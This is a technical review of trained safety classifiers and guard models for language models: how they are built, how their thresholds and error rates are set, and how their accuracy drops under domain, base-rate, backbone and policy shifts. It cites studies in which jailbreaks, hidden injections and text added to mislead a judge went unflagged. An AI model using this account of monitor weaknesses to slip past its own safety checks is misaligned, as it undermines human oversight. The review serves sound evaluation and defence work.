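# Classifier-Based Safety Evaluators under Distribution Shift: Testing, Re-tuning and Drift Detection

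## What a classifier-based safety evaluator is

A classifier-based safety evaluator is a small trained model that scores the inputs or outputs of another AI system for one property, called its metric. Toxicity is a common metric. Others are prompt injection, where a text tries to override the instructions a developer gave a language model, and context adherence, which is whether an answer is based on the documents supplied with the question. The evaluator flags an item when its score passes a set threshold. Developers use these evaluators because people cannot label millions of conversations, and using a large language model to judge every conversation is slow and expensive.

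Much of this scoring happens offline. A developer runs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts, through a model to measure what share of the answers are harmful. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately attack the model, and someone then counts the attacks that worked. The number of responses to score grows quickly. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) ran about 10,000 prompts across 16 language models and four attack techniques, which produced 563,216 prompt–response pairs. Seven automated judges labelled the pairs but agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A red team's reported success rate therefore depends a good deal on which evaluator it uses.

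Evaluators also run on live traffic, where a flag can stop a response before it reaches the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter built at Anthropic in which a classifier that uses very little compute screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In a trial on production traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Google DeepMind runs similar low-compute classifiers in its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). An error in offline use distorts a statistic, while an error on live traffic refuses a legitimate user or lets harmful text through.

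### How developers build them

Most of these evaluators have two parts. A pretrained language model, the backbone, converts the text into vectors, and a small trained part, the head, converts those vectors into a score for one metric. The designs differ mainly in which backbone they use and how much of it the developer trains.

The oldest design is an encoder with an output layer. An encoder is a language model that processes a whole text at once, in both directions, and does not generate text. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes a typical case, ModernBERT-large, an encoder with 395 million parameters and three linear heads that share one summary of the text. Encoders take little compute to run, but *GLiNER Guard* (2026) notes that existing ones are typically narrow in scope and rely on fine-tuning for each task.

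A linear probe dispenses with a separate backbone. While the monitored model processes a conversation it produces internal activations anyway, one vector per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the probe is a weighted sum over those vectors. In the simplest version that Kramár and colleagues test, the score for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}_j + b\right)$$

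where $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$, training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The only added computation is the probe itself. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their best probes, which are somewhat more elaborate than this one, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model doing the same job.

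Guard models are language models fine-tuned to write a verdict. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the model reads the full conversation and generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the Qwen team's guard model, which was trained on more than 1.19 million samples and outputs one of three labels (safe, controversial, unsafe) and a category of harm. Because a generated verdict normally requires a complete response, the team also made a variant for live use, with a classification head that scores each token as it appears.

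The last design keeps the guard model's backbone but trains very little of it. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds in the original *LoRA* paper (2021) a pair of small trainable matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix of the model. If the frozen matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted layer uses

$$W + c\,BA$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, $c$ is a fixed scaling constant and the rank $r$ is small. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 and a rank of 16, that means 32,768 trainable numbers in place of 1,048,576, or about 3%. $B$ starts at zero, so before training the adapter changes nothing. At the monitoring company Fiddler AI, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, adapted every linear layer of a 400-million-parameter model this way with 8.1 million trainable parameters. They also compared the two kinds of output,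 a classification head and a generated verdict word, and found that the choice made little difference to accuracy. The practical attraction of adapters is that one copy of the backbone can serve many metrics, each with its own small set of weights.

All four designs differ from the prompted judge, a general language model that has had no training for the metric and gets its instructions in the prompt. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, appended each text to a fixed detection prompt, ran Gemini on it and parsed the reply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an intermediate case, a model trained for safety classification in general that takes the developer's own written policy as part of its input. The owner of either model can change what counts as unsafe by editing the prompt or policy, whereas the owner of a trained classifier has to collect new labels and retrain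 it, because the definition of the metric is encoded in the weights.

In return, the classifier is fast, low-cost and often accurate. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model, which can also be slow and compute-intensive. This finding is more credible because it counts against OpenAI's own product. Many live systems combine the two approaches and send only the uncertain cases to the expensive judge.

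### Luna-2: one adapter per metric, one output token

Luna-2 is a clear example of the adapter design and the source of a strong claim about how easily such evaluators adapt. Goel, Dsouza and colleagues described it in *Luna-2* (February 2026) while at Galileo, which sold software for evaluating AI applications. Cisco has since bought Galileo, which is now Splunk Agent Observability, and Splunk's *Eval-G1 evaluation models* have the same basic design.

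The backbone is a small open language model, by default Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Its weights stay frozen and all metrics share it. Each metric has its own LoRA adapter, and Goel and colleagues report loading hundreds of these adapters into the memory of one GPU. To score a text for toxicity, the system switches on the toxicity adapter and runs the backbone once over the prompt. A language model ends each such pass with one raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which runs to about 128,000 tokens according to Palackel and Lacey, in *Evals You Can Trust Without the Bill*, a Galileo blog post. Luna-2 keeps two of them, the logits for "true" and "false", and converts them into a score with a two-token softmax:

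$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{\exp(s_{\text{true}})}{\exp(s_{\text{true}}) + \exp(s_{\text{false}})}$$

Suppose the logits are $s_{\text{true}} = 3.1$ and $s_{\text{false}} = 1.6$. Then $\exp(3.1) \approx 22.20$ and $\exp(1.6) \approx 4.95$, so the score is $22.20 / 27.15 \approx 0.82$. The score depends only on the difference between the logits, so it is 0.82 whenever $s_{\text{true}}$ is 1.5 higher than $s_{\text{false}}$.

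The formula discards the other 128,000 or so logits, so the score doesn't show how much probability the model put on "true" and "false" combined. After training, nearly all the probability should be on those two words, but on an unfamiliar kind of text it might not be. If the model gave "true" a probability of 0.0082 and "false" 0.0018, with the remaining 99% on other words, the score would still be 0.82.

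Using a single pass saves time and money because the model writes no explanation. Goel and colleagues report that Luna-2 takes about 150 milliseconds per evaluation, against roughly 3,000 for GPT-4.1 as a prompted judge. They put its cost at one or two cents per thousand evaluations, against $2.00 for GPT-4.1 in the text and $3.60 in a table. The score is also repeatable. Splunk calls the Eval-G1 score a "calibrated probability", which would mean that about 80% of all items scoring 0.8 really are "true". The softmax doesn't guarantee this, so someone has to check it against labelled data.

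### From a score to error rates

The evaluator turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold that somebody has chosen. It would flag an item that scores 0.82 if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.9. Owners often set the threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, set some of their thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. One system may need several thresholds. *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail for models that handle both text and images, has separate thresholds for user queries and responses.

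With the threshold fixed, a test on labelled items gives a confusion table. Here is an invented one, for 1,000 items of which 100 are unsafe:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The usual performance measures all come from these four cells.

- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the evaluator flags: 80/100 = 0.80.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags by mistake: 45/900 = 0.05.
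- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe: 80/125 = 0.64.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe items left alone: (0.80 + 0.95)/2 = 0.875.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71.

Plain accuracy is 935/1,000, which is misleadingly high because an evaluator that never flagged anything would get 900/1,000. That evaluator's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

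ROC-AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. Each threshold produces its own table, which gives one point on the curve. ROC-AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The invented test has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 would mean that the evaluator ranks 85,500 of them correctly.

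Even when a classifier has a high AUC, its error rates can depend heavily on the threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports results at two thresholds for an encoder classifier with an AUC of 0.956. At a threshold of 0.48, recall is 0.86 and precision is 0.93. At 0.13, recall rises to 1.00 and precision falls to 0.63. The reported figures imply that half the test set is unsafe, which gives false positive rates of 6% at the higher threshold and 59% at the lower. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that a probe's threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

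Goel and colleagues report Luna-2's accuracy mainly as F1. The comparison judge is GPT-4.1, which reasons step by step and runs three times on each item. The last column gives results for the same Llama model without an adapter, prompted for a direct answer.

| Metric | Luna-2 | GPT-4.1 judge | Llama 3.2 3B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Context adherence | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
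| Tool selection quality | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Tone | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Personal information | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.21 |

The large gap between the first and last columns is good evidence that training the adapter accounts for most of the performance. The near-tie with GPT-4.1 calls for more caution because the results for tone and personal information come from Galileo's own private test sets. The other three results come from open benchmarks, although Galileo built the one for context adherence.

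Goel and colleagues repeated the context adherence test on seven backbones, and three of them had the same precision (0.87), recall (1.00) and F1 (0.93). An evaluator that answered "true" to every item would get these scores on a test set in which 87% of the answers adhere to their documents. We can only suspect that these three did so, because the paper does not state which class counts as positive. If they did, a constant answer gets an F1 of 0.93 on this test, and the default backbone's 0.95 is less impressive than it looks. Under the same assumption, that backbone's precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.96 imply that it passes roughly half of the unsupported answers a safety evaluator is meant to catch.

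### What can change after the test

Each figure above describes an evaluator's performance on one dataset, under one definition of the metric. Distribution shift is any difference between the data an evaluator was trained or tested on and the data it now scores. Different kinds of shift need different fixes.

Input shift is a change in the texts while the correct label for any given text stays the same. For example, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and then had to apply them to very long ones.

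Base-rate shift is a change in the share of items that are unsafe. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the invented evaluator keeps its recall of 0.80 and its false positive rate of 0.05, but its precision drops from 0.64 to 0.14. Base rates can differ even within a single published dataset. Alderete and colleagues trained on prompts that were 59.1% unsafe and tested on prompts that were 52.8% unsafe. The difference arose partly because one training file repeated thousands of unsafe prompts.

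Policy shift is a change in what counts as unsafe, so that the same text needs a different label. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for this purpose, which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. For the largest version of the model, switching from strict to loose mode, with the same weights, raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 (out of 100) on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another benchmark, Aegis. The two benchmarks seem to be labeled by different standards of what is unsafe.

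Evaluator change is a change to the evaluator's weights, backbone, prompt or hosted version. For example, a team might replace its prompted judge with a cheaper model. Palackel and Lacey warn that every prompt tuned for the old judge then needs tuning again.

Drift is a decline over time in how often an evaluator agrees with the labels its owners intend. Any of these changes can cause it, and several may happen at once. When a bank adopts an evaluator built for a general chatbot, the vocabulary, the share of unsafe requests and the rules about financial advice all change on the first day.

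### The re-tuning claim

To handle a change of domain, Goel and colleagues propose a head "quickly re-tuned on a small in-house dataset". Re-tuning here means training the adapter further on labelled examples from the setting where it will be used.

The idea is plausible because an adapter has few parameters and takes little compute to train. Palackel and Lacey of Galileo say the fine-tuning takes hours once the data exists. The backbone stays frozen and each metric has its own adapter, so re-tuning the toxicity adapter cannot damage the one for prompt injection. In the same post, they admit that re-tuning is necessary, since without it a small model will underperform a frontier judge on a customer's specific domain.

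None of this shows that re-tuning restores the lost accuracy. Showing that would require training a head in one domain, measuring its accuracy in a second, re-tuning it on a stated number of labels from the second domain, and measuring it again there on items it had not trained on. Goel and colleagues trained heads on internal data and got good results on outside benchmarks, which covers part of the first two steps. They don't report re-tuning a head for a new domain and measuring the recovery, and they list automated re-tuning on fresh user data as future work.

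The word "small" is just as vague. The figures on vendors' pages range from "a few dozen" expert labels, which Splunk says its software expands into thousands of training examples, to roughly 4,000 samples in Galileo's documentation. The claim may be true, but it comes from the companies selling the product and is untested, so anyone who plans to rely on quick re-tuning needs evidence from another source.

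## Why a narrow evaluator loses accuracy in a new domain

Whether a small labelled set can restore an evaluator's accuracy depends on why it fell. The head may rely on features that don't carry over to the new texts. The head may also still rank texts correctly, but with a threshold that is too high or too low. Or the evaluator may work as well as before, but the traffic or the rules have changed.

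### Shortcuts in the training data

Training reduces a head's errors on the training examples, so the head can come to rely on any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to safety. Developers usually train a safety classifier on several public datasets combined, and many of these datasets contain only one class. For example, the Enron corpus contains only benign office emails, and AdvBench contains only harmful requests. A head trained on both can do well by scoring anything that looks like an office email as safe, but that rule misses injections that attackers hide in emails.

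An ordinary test won't expose the problem, because its items come from the same datasets as the training items and the shortcut works on them too. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect by holding out whole datasets. The study pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training. The classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin trained the probe on four fifths of the pooled prompts and tested it on the rest. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained it on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

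ROC-AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with datasets held out. Across four language models the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy dataset by dataset:

| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
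| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The size of the loss is hard to predict. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, yet the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when it had not trained on them. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama 3.1 8B as the backbone and none with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model.

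Are shortcuts responsible? They are certainly available. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing. To find out whether the safety classifier used such information, Fomin retrained it on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features that ideally each represent one concept. Each feature $j$ then got a retention score

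$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$. If removing one dataset at least halves the weight, the feature probably depended on that dataset. By this test 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts. The share is sensitive to the cutoff, running from 14% to 56% under stricter and looser definitions.

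But deleting those 14 features changed AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features seem to carry the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. In a more informative experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the datasets. This should have helped if those directions had nothing to do with safety, but accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with the ones that identify an attack, so there is no way to remove the first without losing some of the second. Of seven standard fixes, the best gained 0.7 points.

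Some of the gap probably has other causes. The 0.912 figure pools scores from separately trained probes, one per held-out dataset, so it falls if the probes score on different scales, even if each ranks its own dataset well. The datasets also define "malicious" differently (Deepset's attacks include attempts to elicit political bias). The result is still strong evidence that a near-perfect score on pooled benchmarks is a poor guide to accuracy on a new source of text. More varied training data helps to some extent, but Kramár and colleagues found that their Gemini probes also needed a better architecture to generalise broadly.

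### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Shortcuts can affect any head, including one on a frozen backbone. Training that also changes the backbone's internal features adds another risk, which Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analysed in a two-layer linear model,

$$f(x) = v^{\top} B x$$

where the matrix $B$ turns an input $x$ into features and the head $v$ turns the features into a prediction. Pretraining supplies a good $B$. Linear probing trains only $v$, and full fine-tuning trains both.

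The gradient for $B$ is built entirely from the training inputs, so fine-tuning changes the features only along the directions in which those inputs vary. The head adapts to the changed features and then no longer fits the unchanged ones.

A small invented example shows the effect. Each text has two properties, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its correct score is $x_1 + x_2$. The model computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and multiplies it by a head weight $v$. Pretraining has already found the ideal values $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so $v = 1$ would give every text the correct score. In all the training texts, however, $x_2 = 0$. Linear probing arrives at $v = 1$. Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ raises $v$ and $b_1$ together, and with very small steps $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays at its starting value of 1. Training ends when $vb_1 = 1$, at $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $v \approx 0.79$. The model now scores every training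 text correctly, but $b_2$ is still 1, so a text with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ gets a score of 0.79 instead of 1.

If the head had started at $v = 1$, nothing would have changed. In Kumar and colleagues' theorem, the minimum error outside the training domain likewise depends on the starting head, and rises with its distance from the ideal one. They therefore suggest training the head alone first, then fine-tuning everything.

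The experiments used image classifiers. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on images like the training images (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on ten shifted test sets (59.3% against 66.2%). Training in two stages gave 85.7% on the familiar images and 68.9% on the shifted sets. Fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the two shifted sets that most closely resembled the original data, as the theory predicts. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones, whereas in the linear model directions outside the training data don't move at all.

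The theorem doesn't transfer directly to a LoRA adapter because it relies on fine-tuning leaving features unchanged along input directions that never occur in training. LoRA adds a term $cBA$, where $B$ is LoRA's own matrix, not the feature extractor above, and $A$ starts at random values. For an unseen direction $u$, $Au$ is generally not zero, so the adapter's output $cBAu$ changes once training moves $B$ away from zero. An adapter can therefore alter the features of unfamiliar text without any training signal about whether the change is good. This could be more or less harmful than the distortion in the theorem.

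The output layer's starting point also matters. An encoder with a new, randomly initialised output layer resembles the case that Kumar and colleagues analysed. Luna-2 uses the existing logits for "true" and "false", so its output layer is already trained, which should reduce the distortion. It is unclear by how much, since the same backbone did poorly on some metrics without an adapter.

LoRA may also cause distortion, even though it trains few parameters. With well-chosen learning rates, Alderete and colleagues got 84.45% from LoRA and 84.07% from full fine-tuning on a prompt-safety task, so the adapter was flexible enough to match full training. They made that comparison within one published dataset. A test for distortion would compare an adapter with a linear probe on the same backbone, in a domain that neither had trained on.

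### When scores move but the ranking survives

A head can also make many more errors in a new domain even if it separates safe from unsafe texts as well as before. Suppose the logits of safe and unsafe texts are normally distributed with means of −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The evaluator then misses 2.3% of unsafe texts and flags 2.3% of safe ones.

Now the evaluator moves to a new domain where the writing is more formal, and every logit falls by 1.5. The mean logit for unsafe texts is now 0.5, only slightly above the threshold, and the evaluator misses 30.9% of them. AUC stays the same because the ranking of safe and unsafe texts hasn't changed. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −1.5 restores both original error rates. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is a change from 0.5 to about 0.18.

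In a different domain, the safe texts might score as before while the mean score of the unsafe texts falls to 0, perhaps because the attacks use unfamiliar wording. The two groups' scores would then overlap much more. Setting the threshold to −1 would make the two error rates equal, but each would still be 15.9%.

| | Safe mean | Unsafe mean | AUC | Missed at threshold 0 | False alarms at threshold 0 | Equal error rates after moving the threshold |
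|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original domain | −2 | 2 | 0.998 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| All scores fall by 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 30.9% | 0.02% | 2.3% |
| Only unsafe scores fall | −2 | 0 | 0.921 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Judged only by missed attacks, the evaluator fails seriously in both new domains, but a new threshold fully repairs only one of them. In real data, the problem a new threshold can fix and the problem it can't tend to occur together. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. For BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, F1 was 17 points lower at the default threshold of 0.5 than at the best one. However, 95% of BIPIA is malicious, so a threshold that flags nearly everything gets a high F1. The AUC there was only 0.655, too low for any threshold to make the evaluator a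 good one.

### A different share of unsafe items

How far precision falls when unsafe items become rarer follows from a formula. If a share $\pi$ of items is unsafe, recall is $R$ and the false positive rate is $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

An evaluator with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has a precision of 94.7% on a test set that is half unsafe, but only 26.9% on traffic that is 2% unsafe. Out of 10,000 items from that traffic, it flags 180 of the 200 unsafe ones and 490 of the 9,800 safe ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags are false alarms. Benchmarks are often close to evenly balanced, while most live traffic is benign, so this drop is normal when an evaluator is deployed.

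Keeping precision at 94.7% with the same recall at the lower base rate would require the false positive rate to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A stricter threshold could achieve that, but it would lower recall. When Fomin tightened the threshold so that the false positive rate fell from 3.0% to 0.4%, the share of jailbreaks the probe caught on held-out datasets fell from 55.6% to 20.4%.

A change in base rate also makes calibrated scores wrong. Suppose a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of being unsafe on the balanced test set, or odds of 9 to 1. When unsafe items make up 2% of traffic, the odds before looking at the text are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for a text with that score become 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%.

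These calculations assume that recall and the false positive rate stay fixed, which requires the unsafe items to be the same sort as before, only rarer. That is often false in a new domain. If the remaining attacks are mostly subtle, recall falls too.

### A new backbone under an old head

If the backbone changes, the same text produces a different vector, and the head's old weights may no longer fit the new vectors. Probes face the most risk because developers update the monitored model for reasons unrelated to the probe. A guard model with its own frozen backbone avoids the problem until its owner replaces it.

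Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported a failure of this kind in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and used two Qwen models to convert each into a single vector (an embedding), which they scaled to length 1. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the vectors, perturbed the test vectors to imitate an update to the embedding model, and scored them with the unchanged classifier. With a perturbation of size 0.02, AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is chance. Monitoring confidence would have given little warning, because the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8.

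The study did not update any model, though, and there are good reasons to doubt that its perturbations resemble a real update. Sahoo and colleagues describe a perturbation of size 0.02 as a rotation of about 1°, but their formula for random drift adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 separately to each of the 896 coordinates. The noise therefore has a typical length of $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, compared with 1 for the embedding, and turns the vector by about 31°. The formula also draws new noise for each comment, which destroys information, whereas an update applies the same new weights to every text.

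Sahoo and colleagues also test a perturbation that adds one fixed vector to every embedding. As written, this should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUC almost unchanged, yet they report that it fell to near chance here too. The published equations don't explain that result. Sahoo and colleagues warn that real updates may behave differently from their perturbations.

Studies of real updates have found smaller and more varied losses. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four metrics on two open models, modified the models in twelve ways, and tested the original probes on the modified versions. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the base model was also quantized. The median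 loss after fine-tuning was between 0.04 and 0.06, compared with 0.35 in the simulation. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes degrade more after fine-tuning for refusals than after quantization alone.

The losses in Duan's study varied a lot by metric. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUC in 57% of cases, while probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe did so in 8%. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC. The activations still contained the information, but along a different direction from the one the old probe weights used. A LoRA adapter can therefore change a model's internal features substantially, despite its small size.

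A probe's threshold can also fail while its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of safe prompts, then replaced the backbone with a publicly released successor and kept the probe and threshold. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Between two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, the probe instead missed more unsafe prompts, and recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUC changed by at most 0.006 in all 18 comparisons.

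The score shift in the invented example also occurs in real models. Shire and Kim registered predictions in advance for 63 comparisons, and in 57 of them the change in the mean and spread of the safe scores accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. The failures occurred in 8 of 9 updates in a first group and 3 of 9 in a second. Most updates in the first group replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version, and both models received raw text without the usual chat formatting, so routine updates to a deployed chatbot may be more like those in the second group.

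It is unclear why Duan found frequent losses in AUC while Shire and Kim found almost none. Shire and Kim trained on more examples and averaged activations over many tokens, while Duan read only the last token of the prompt. Either difference could make a probe more stable. Both studies found that a real update usually leaves the safety information in place. Sahoo and colleagues' figure of 50% is therefore a poor forecast of an update's effect, but their warning that an evaluator can fail without a visible loss of confidence is still reasonable.

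### A new policy

A policy change can make an evaluator wrong even if it scores every text as before. A general chatbot may be allowed to suggest which shares to buy, while a bank may forbid its chatbot to do so. An evaluator trained on the general policy has learned to label such answers safe.

In the earlier example, 200 of the evaluator's 10,000 items are unsafe, and the bank's new rule makes another 500 unsafe. If the evaluator flags these 500 at the same 5% rate as other items it was trained to treat as safe, it catches 25 of them, and its overall recall falls from 90% to 29% (205 of 700). Precision rises slightly, from 26.9% to 30.6%, because 25 former false alarms now count as correct. Lowering the threshold helps little, because the newly forbidden answers score no higher than similar permitted ones.

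Tests against the old labels would show no loss of accuracy. Further training on those labels would reinforce the old policy, so somebody has to decide which examples the new rule affects and relabel them.

Published guard models also go through such changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard moved from a scheme of 6 categories to one of 13 hazards, and that developers trained and tested each version under its own scheme. Shire and Kim left successive Llama Guard releases out of their main comparisons because a difference between two versions could come from the new categories as easily as from the new weights.

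To isolate the effect of policy, a test must hold the content fixed and change only the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images. Its benchmark describes each image by detailed visual attributes and computes the correct label from an explicit rule, so the same image can be allowed under one policy and forbidden under another. It also keeps some policies out of training, much as Fomin kept out datasets, to check whether a guardrail can apply a policy it wasn't trained on. An evaluator with a single fixed head and no policy in its input cannot pass such a test, because it gives an image the same score whichever policy applies.

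## How much accuracy is lost: the measured cases

Published losses in accuracy range from almost none to enough to make an evaluator do worse than chance. Most of the studies change several things at once, so it is often hard to tell what caused a drop, or whether the evaluator was ever accurate on the new kind of text.

### Same content, different wording

The cleanest experiment changes only the style of a response. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-labelled model responses, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a formal news item and a story. New human labels for the rewrites matched the old ones at least 99% of the time, so any new evaluator errors came from the change of style.

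The four judges were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, and a classifier released with HarmBench. They lost the most accuracy on stories.

| Judge | Unsafe responses missed: original | As stories | Safe responses flagged: original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
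| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The biggest rise, 24 points, comes from 12 responses out of 50. Treating the two sets as independent samples gives a rough 95% range of 8 to 40 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The three judges that missed more unsafe stories also raised fewer false alarms, as happens when all the scores fall and the threshold stays the same. A lower threshold might therefore recover some of the loss. The HarmBench classifier's overall accuracy fell by only 8 points, from 83% to 75%.

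Llama Guard and WildGuard stayed within about two points of their original accuracy in all three styles. Eiras and colleagues note that both were released after the dataset and may have been trained on it or on similar data. Style changes are also much milder than deliberate manipulation. When the researchers added text to the responses to mislead the judge, WildGuard missed every unsafe one.

The wording of a guard model's instructions can affect its accuracy as much as the wording of the response it classifies. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guard models on 1,445 prompts with seven instruction templates each. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%. ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, and was 63.2% with its own template.

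### New prompts

Young's main experiment compared guard models on about 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 that Young had created for the study. Accuracy fell for all of them, by very different amounts:

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% |
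| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The two columns are not quite comparable because about 500 of the public prompts are benign, against 10 of the new ones. Accuracy in the second column is therefore almost entirely recall on harmful prompts. Young also gives separate accuracies for harmful and benign prompts over the whole collection, which allows a fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts and about 30% of the harmful new ones, so the different mix of harmful and benign prompts doesn't explain its drop.

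For Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, the same calculation gives about 50% on both sets. Young recommends the model as the best at generalising because its gap is only 6.5 points, but a model that does badly on the public prompts has little accuracy to lose. Granite Guardian also labelled only 49.9% of all harmful prompts as harmful and 12.5% as safe, which leaves 38% with neither verdict. Presumably these were mostly outputs that Young's parsing program couldn't read, including some where the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it. It was right on 80% of the harmful prompts where it gave a readable verdict, so the small gap may reflect the output format more than any skill at generalising.

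Qwen3Guard may have done so much worse on the new prompts because of contamination, meaning that it had trained on the public test prompts. This is plausible for a model with more than a million training samples, but Young acknowledges having no direct evidence of it. Some public prompts are also hard. Across all the guard models, the error rate was 57% on jailbreaks that people had used in the wild in 2022 and 2023, compared with 9–28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of mostly direct requests.

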